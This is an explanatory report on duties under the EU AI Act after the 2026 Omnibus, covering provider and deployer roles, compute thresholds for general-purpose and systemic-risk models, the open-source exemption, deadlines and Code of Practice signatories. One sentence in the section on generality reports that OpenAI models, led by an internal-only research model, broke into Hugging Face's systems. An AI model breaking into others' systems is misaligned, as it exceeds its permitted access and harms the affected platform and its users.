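# Duties under the EU AI Act: the major AI model developers and the companies that use their models

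## Models, systems and the roles companies play under the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main rules start to apply in stages that run until August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026.

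The Act is product law, like the EU's rules on toys, lifts and medical devices, and it uses the same terms, such as CE marks, importers, distributors and market surveillance. Under such law, a company's duties depend on whether it makes a product, brings it onto the market, resells it or uses it. The Act therefore has no category of "AI company". Article 3 uses the word "operator" to cover six roles: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) also starts from six categories of actor. A company with two roles has both sets of duties. The roles that matter most between a model developer and its business customers are provider and deployer.

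### Models and systems

A model is a component, and a system is the product that contains it. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission quotes the Act's recital 97, under which models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A developer must add something, such as a user interface, to turn a model into a system. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model that generates its answers is one of its components.

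The Act sets separate rules for only one kind of model, the general-purpose AI model (GPAI model). A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Large generative models are the typical example, and the Commission judges generality partly by the amount of computation used in training. The term "AI system" is much broader. It covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. An AI system need not contain a GPAI model, so a small program that a bank trained on its own loan records can be one.

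According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules for AI systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for GPAI models apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. If one model runs in both a tool that ranks job applicants and a video game, its developer has the same duties for both. The maker of the hiring tool must follow the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are systems with a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or with a safety function in a regulated product. The maker of the game may have almost no duties. The Commission cites an estimate from the time of its original proposal that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements to meet. That estimate predates ChatGPT and doesn't account for the duty of every system provider and deployer to support AI literacy among staff.

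The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting on their own. The Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and will count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The rules for models and the rules for systems can therefore both apply to it.

### A lab, a software firm and a bank

A single hiring tool can involve three companies. For example, a lab in San Francisco trains a GPAI model and sells access to it through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. A software firm in Dublin builds a hiring tool on the model and sells the tool under its own brand. A bank in Frankfurt buys the tool and uses it to rank job applicants.

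The lab is the model provider, meaning a company that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can do this through an API, a cloud service, a software library or a download, by copying the model onto a customer's own machines, or by putting it inside a chatbot or phone app.

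A company can be the provider of a model it did not train. A lab that pays a contractor to develop a model and then releases it itself is still the provider. A lab also remains the provider if it uploads its model to an online repository hosted by another company. When a consortium commissions a model, the European Commission (2025) usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it says the consortium itself may be the provider and each case should be judged on its facts.

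The Dublin firm is a system provider because it develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name. It is also a downstream provider, the Act's term for a system provider that integrates an AI model into its product. The firm uses another company's model, but the definition also covers companies that integrate their own. Model providers must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties.

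The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. It has no duties under the rules for GPAI models, which apply only to the model's provider. The rules for AI systems, by contrast, place duties on providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market. The employer is not the model's provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

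One company can hold several of these roles at once. If the lab also sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, it is both a model provider and a system provider, with both sets of duties. If its recruiters use the Dublin firm's tool, it is also a deployer. The bank can become a provider without selling anything, because "putting into service" under Article 3 includes supplying a system for one's own use. If the bank builds its own applicant-ranking tool on the lab's API and runs it under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer of that tool.

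In-house use is harder to classify when nobody outside the company can buy the model. The European Commission treats internal use as placing the model on the market at least where the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 contains an exception for a model that a developer builds into its own system, but all its conditions must be met. In the Commission's summary, the use must be purely internal and must not be essential to any outside product or affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable class. So a developer that puts a system built on a systemic-risk model into service in the EU cannot rely on the exception, even if only its own engineers use the system.

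### Why "enterprise user" misleads

Model developers and their customers often speak of "enterprise users", but the phrase has no legal meaning under the AI Act. It is not among the 68 definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and the Omnibus did not add it.

The phrase "enterprise user" describes who buys from whom, but a company's duties under the Act depend on what it does with the model. The Dublin firm and the Frankfurt bank could both hold enterprise accounts with the lab, on the same price plan and contract. If the bank's staff use the lab's chatbot to draft letters, the bank is a deployer of a system with few duties attached. The Dublin firm, which uses its account to rank job applicants for its clients, is the provider of a high-risk system. If a team at the bank builds its own ranking tool, the bank is a deployer for the letters and a provider for the tool. A single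 summary of "what enterprise users must do" would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

The word "provider" also causes confusion, because in ordinary business speech it means any vendor. A bank that asks whether "our AI provider" complies with the Act may be asking about the lab's duties for the model or the Dublin firm's duties for the hiring tool. An assurance about the model does not establish that the tool meets its own requirements. It is safer to determine the role separately for each product, starting with whose name is on it.

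### Companies outside the EU

The AI Act also applies to companies based outside the EU, including those with a head office in San Francisco. Under Article 2, as amended and reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers anyone who places a GPAI model or an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are located. It covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. It also covers system providers and deployers elsewhere when people in the EU use the system's output. A recruitment agency in New York that runs the hiring tool and sends its rankings to the bank in Frankfurt would be covered for that reason.

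The rule about output mentions only systems. For a model, the test is still whether it is on the EU market, and it can get there inside another company's product. For example, the lab might sell only to a Singapore firm that builds the model into a hiring tool and sells the tool to the bank. The European Commission considers the model to reach the EU market when the tool does, and the lab to be the model's provider. The lab can avoid this only by excluding use and distribution in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems meant for the EU. If the lab has done so and the Singapore firm sells into the EU anyway, that firm becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document the model and publish a summary of the training data, even though it did not train the model and may never have seen the data.

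That allocation is the European Commission's interpretation. Its *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that prefers another reading should expect to argue for it.

Before placing a model on the market, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative. This is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement if they meet certain conditions. The Act's exclusions, which apply regardless of location, include AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models or systems that exist solely for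 scientific research and development.

### When the duties apply

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the legislators separated it from the rest and fast-tracked it so that new deadlines for high-risk systems would take effect before the old one of 2 August 2026. Technical standards and the national authorities were late. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

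The Omnibus moves the dates for high-risk systems but not those for models. It replaces points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and keeps point (b), which sets when the duties for models begin. It also does not change Article 111(3), on older models, or the definitions of provider and deployer.

| Date | What applies | Who has the duty | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of banned practices; AI literacy | System providers and deployers | Date unchanged; softer literacy duty |
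| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models | Model providers | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties, including fines | Model providers | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | System providers and deployers | Date unchanged, except for marking by older systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | System providers | New four-month grace period |
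| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | System providers and deployers | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Model providers | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | System providers and deployers | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products and their safety parts | System providers and deployers | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

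Guidance from before July 2026 gives the correct start dates for the model duties but outdated ones for the high-risk system duties. Some of the European Commission's own answers give the old high-risk dates.

The compliance date for older models can also apply to new releases. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run (the main training run that builds a model's general abilities) as the same model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. A provider that releases a version in December 2026 can therefore have until 2 August 2027 to comply if an earlier version was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

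Older high-risk systems are treated even more leniently. If the Dublin firm puts its hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The European Union's signed *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains in a recital that if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are also protected. A firm that often reworks its software may soon lose this protection. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the protection ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

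### The Code of Practice

Model providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the European Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model providers, and its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and the European Union's legislators noted in the Omnibus that such codes give no "presumption of conformity", so signing it does not by itself prove that a company complies. Developers that do not sign are still bound by the Act and have to satisfy the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

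## How a model is classed as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk

A model developer's duties, and the chapters of the Code of Practice that concern it, depend on how the Act classes each of its models. A model can fall outside the model rules, be an ordinary general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, or be a GPAI model with systemic risk. To class a model, the European Commission starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

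A model that generates text or images normally counts as a GPAI model if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. If it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, Article 51 of the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The lower threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so a court could set it aside.

### The test for generality

Article 3(63) requires a GPAI model to have "significant generality", but it contains no test that a developer could run. Recital 98 gives a rough indication by describing models that have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a working criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate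 language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission put language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

The Commission based the 10^23 FLOP threshold on estimates of the training compute for eight unnamed, widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number after deciding that several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, and so a poor guide to what the Act should cover.

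The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not a GPAI model if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model trained with less is one if it is broadly capable. The guidelines illustrate this with models that each took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | GPAI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on broad internet data | Yes | Likely |
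| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it does only this |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, if it does only this |
| Sharpens images or fills in damaged parts | Yes | No, if it does only this |
| Composes music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No, if it does only this |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

The European Commission considers it infeasible to list exactly which capabilities and tasks make a model general-purpose, so some cases remain unclear. A speech transcriber and a general chatbot are easy to classify, but none of the examples covers a model that drafts, summarises and answers questions within a single field such as law. The developer of such a model would have to argue for a classification based on what the model can do, and would be wise to keep the test results.

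The definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But an unreleased model isn't automatically exempt, because the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Writing after the incident, Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

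### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It would overstate the total for a model that uses only some of them each time.

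For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters takes six times that number of operations per token, or 420 billion. Training it on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 63 times the threshold for GPAI models but only 63% of the threshold for systemic risk, so the model is a GPAI model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk. With the same number of parameters, it would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens.

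Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, exceeds the presumption threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six operations per parameter gives 2.43 trillion operations per token and a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching Meta's published figure. The 70-billion example used almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the size of the model.

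However, a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one if it is trained on much more data. One of the Commission's eight reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but meets the criterion because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated text counts each time the model is trained on it, so the Commission treats 61 billion tokens read 164 times as about 10 trillion tokens.

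A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% use, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Either method is acceptable if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions.

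For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, but for 10^25 it generally counts the cumulative total of all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Under the second rule, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute used to train each. The 6.3 × 10^24 in the example above is therefore a minimum when assessing systemic risk, and using a lot of compute to generate private synthetic data could take the same model above 10^25.

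The cumulative total leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available synthetic data. It also leaves out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains another model to imitate the parent. This exclusion matters because a distilled model can take on abilities that took far more compute to produce than its own total includes.

### Crossing 10^25 and notifying the Commission

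Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a GPAI model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission says this standard is not fixed, and it rises as the best models improve. The training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations stays the same until it is amended, and exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model meets the standard.

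A developer whose model crosses 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks run from when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers reserve their chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. The notice can therefore be due months before there is a finished model to test.

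If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer must still keep track of the model's training compute. Further training by the same developer adds to the total even after release, so a model can cross the threshold while customers are using it. A company must also notify the Commission if it alters another developer's systemic-risk model so heavily that the company becomes the provider.

In the notice, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it calculated the estimate. Developers send the notice through EU SEND, the platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* prescribe for confidential documents. When the model duties began on 2 August 2025, developers that were already training or planning such a model for later release had two weeks to report it.

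### Rebutting the presumption

When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The obvious way to do this is to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and it strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is expected to use.

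The Commission compares the model with the best models at the time of notification. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance of escaping the classification in 2026 than it would have had in 2024, especially as the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer cannot escape the classification by arguing that safety measures such as filters make the model safe, since in the Commission's view the risk still exists and the filters are part of managing it.

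Before refusing, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The duties still apply while the Commission decides. If it refuses, they apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a developer that waited for the decision before complying would already be in breach. If it accepts, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

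### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use. As adopted in 2024, the list also includes benchmark results and market reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wide adoption by companies can therefore count towards the designation of even a fairly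 small model.

The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of such a designation. The developer must wait at least six months after the decision to ask for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model if its developer did not report that it had crossed the threshold. The duties then apply from the date the model crossed it, and the developer risks a fine for not reporting. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

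### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source GPAI models can be exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to downstream providers and, if they are outside the EU, appointing an authorised representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The reasoning is that outsiders can already see how an open-source model is built, but usually learn little from its release about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

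To qualify, the developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. Many models that their developers describe as "open" would fail the licence condition. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a separate licence above 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading even the smaller Llama 3.1 models would not qualify. The Commission does accept licences that require credit to the original developer, or that include narrow, proportionate safety restrictions that don't single out particular groups of users.

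The developer must not make money from access to the model either. It loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, makes them buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with paid access or advertising. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data only for the model's security. The developer may still sell optional services, such as consulting, and the Commission even accepts premium versions with extra features as long as the open model remains free and usable.

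A model with systemic risk cannot qualify for the open-source exemption, whatever its licence. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so even if Meta removed the user limit from the licence, the documentation duties would still apply unless the Commission also accepted a rebuttal. A model can also lose the exemption after release if further training takes it over the threshold or the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

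### When the developer has excluded the EU

If the Singapore firm in the earlier example sells into the EU after the lab has clearly excluded that market, the firm becomes the model's provider. The model's classification stays the same, so if the lab used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, the firm would have to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for systemic risk. The firm might have to estimate the compute from published figures, and it would have little information to use if the lab had kept the relevant details secret.

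A licence that excludes the EU would also probably fail the conditions for the open-source exemption. The Commission says that a licence must allow use with very few restrictions, and that checks on who may access an open model must not discriminate by country of origin. Without the exemption, the Singapore firm would have to meet the full documentation requirements.

### Whether compute measures capability

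The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but defends using it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. For systemic risk, compute has the further advantage that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but developers can only forecast the results before they train the model. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to identify GPAI models in future.

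The legislators expected the 10^25 threshold to become outdated. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an initial threshold and provides for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve. When the European Commission explained the threshold in 2024, only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

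People with different aims pushed to revise the threshold for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in debates about AI risk, also supported a revision.

A higher threshold would exclude models that needed a lot of compute but no longer rank among the best. But it would also miss more of the models whose capabilities exceed what their compute suggests, whether through distillation or better training methods. The Commission would then have to find those models and designate them one by one. The case for raising the threshold is therefore stronger if designation works well, which is open to some doubt. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act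 secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February 2026 that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk.

In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The Omnibus did not change it, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's website still has 10^25. The Commission can change the figure without another general reform. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, a simpler procedure for updating details of a law. Under the consolidated text, a developer that considers the figure out of date must still notify the Commission, and can contest only its own model's classification, through a rebuttal.

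## Which developers have been named as model providers

The AI Act names no company. A developer that fits the definition of a model provider has the duties even if no EU official has said so. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, the Commission designates large platforms such as Alphabet and Apple as "gatekeepers", and their duties follow from the designation. Developers must classify themselves under the AI Act, and outsiders who want to know which ones it covers must rely on evidence that varies widely in quality.

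The best evidence that a company is a model provider would be an official list or a formal designation. The next best is the company's own acts, such as signing the Code of Practice or publishing the training-data summary that only model providers must publish. Press reports that the Commission has sent a company formal questions are weaker, mainly because the Commission seldom confirms which companies it has questioned. Outside estimates of training compute and forecasts made before the duties began in August 2025 are weaker still.

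### The list that Article 52 requires

Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the Commission's public list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced the designation of any particular model.

The Commission must know more than it has made public. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify it of systemic-risk models, and its AI Office, which supervises model providers, has been discussing compliance with those developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. The Commission must therefore have its own working list, with at least one company on it that has not signed, but it names nobody in either group.

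The Article 52 list would in any case leave out ordinary GPAI models, and the Act provides for no public register of those.

Without a list, much depends on what developers declare about themselves. In November 2026 The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, including claims about compute. A developer that underestimates its compute could leave itself out of the top class, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

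Other EU institutions do name companies as examples. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of GPAI models. The briefing has no legal force, though all three companies have signed the Code.

### Who has signed the Code of Practice

The closest thing to an official list of model providers is the list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In September 2026 the page listed 21 full signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer.

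xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission notes on the same page that xAI "will have to demonstrate compliance" with the transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means. This is unusually direct. The Commission is saying in public that a named company has a model provider's duties, and the company is one that declined two of the Code's three chapters.

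Meta is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek or the other well-known Chinese developers. None of them was on the earlier versions either.

The list used to be longer. On 4 August 2025, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 full signatories, the same number Kroet gave in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A later version of the page listed 28. Adding xAI gives the 29 signatories that the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted in early 2026, when the AI Office set up a working group for them. By 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the page listed 21.

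| Version of the list | Full signatories | New names | Names no longer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First list | None |
| Around early 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

The Commission's page gives no reason for the eight departures. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so some firms may have left before fines became possible. The AI Office may also have removed firms that were not model providers and had no plans to become providers. This is a guess, but the second explanation fits the names slightly better, since none of the eight is a prominent model developer and every large lab that signed in 2025 is still listed.

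### Refusals and reservations

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that Kaplan also sided with about 40 large businesses that had petitioned for a pause. Kaplan predicted that the Code would hold back the release of the most advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

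Some of the companies that signed had similar complaints. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Google warned of slow approvals, having to reveal trade secrets and demands that went beyond existing EU copyright law. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google's parent company, said the final version was an improvement but that the Act and the Code could still slow AI down in Europe. xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". OpenAI was more positive and described the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules and expand there.

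Google, xAI and Meta all thought the EU was asking for too much, but they made three different decisions about signing the Code. A company's signature is therefore poor evidence that it agrees with the Code. It may only have decided that following the Code would be less trouble than defending its own methods.

The Commission answered that each company could choose whether to sign, according to EU sources cited by TechInformed. It also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A group representing Apple, Google, Meta and several European companies separately asked the EU to postpone the Act by at least two years, and the EU refused.

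### What signing changes

Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies with the Act, but does not make it a model provider or exempt it from the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the duties of all model providers and the extra duties for systemic risk. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

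That benefit applies chapter by chapter, so xAI has it for safety and security but not for transparency or copyright. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. Under the draft guidelines of April 2025, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission could also treat commitments under the Code as a reason to reduce a fine.

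A company can sign the Code or withdraw from it fairly easily. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign the form. There is no deadline, so Meta could still sign. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version.

A model provider that has not signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its duties under the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. If Meta, which rejected the Code, takes that suggestion, it will have to justify each difference. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The Office will typically want more detail from them, including about changes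 they make to a model after release.

### Why a signature does not prove that a firm is a model provider

The Commission accepts signatures from any provider "or potential future provider" of a GPAI model, so a company can be on the list before it has released a model, and perhaps without ever releasing one.

ServiceNow, a signatory, sells software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal work. It would be a model provider if it had released its own GPAI model in the EU, but only a downstream provider if it built other companies' models into its software without heavily altering them. Its signature is compatible with either role, so classifying it would require identifying a particular model and finding out who developed it, how capable it is and under whose name it reached the EU.

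The same goes for Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company. Fastweb has also signed a separate code on AI-generated content from June 2026, which is for providers and deployers of generative AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. The Commission gives Fastweb, Lufthansa, Iberdrola and Bulgari as examples of companies that signed the code's second section, which is for deployers. Fastweb has therefore signed both a code for companies that develop models and a section for companies that use AI systems, but neither signature establishes its role for a given product.

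A full signature also doesn't show that a company has a model with systemic risk, so the list doesn't distinguish OpenAI from a small firm without one. Developers that have no such model and don't plan to build one may sign the safety and security chapter voluntarily if they specify which of their models it will apply to.

### Training-data summaries and the Chinese developers

A published training-data summary is in one way better evidence than a signature, because only model providers have to publish one and it covers models already on the market. A company that publishes one is in effect treating itself as a model provider. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) mentions summaries from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, among others.

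The 39 summaries come from fewer than 39 companies, because Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family. Google covers a whole family in one document. The researchers found the summaries hard to locate, so they may have missed some. By their preliminary estimate, another 20 models should have had a summary but didn't, not counting older models with a deadline in 2027.

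AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei have all released models recently, and that press reports describe Moonshot's Kimi K3 as comparable to the larger American models.

Being based in China or using an open-source licence does not exempt these companies from publishing a summary. But a missing summary does not prove a breach, since the summary for an older model may not be due until August 2027, or the developer may have excluded the EU. Each model has to be checked individually, and most Chinese models have no signature or summary to start from.

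### Companies that the Commission has questioned

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

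The Commission did not publish the names of the developers that received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview with Euractiv only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, and got no immediate reply.

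Even without names, the number of requests shows that at least nine recipients had not signed the Code, which had only 22 signatories at the time, including xAI. The AI Office evidently believes that there are model providers well beyond its list of signatories.

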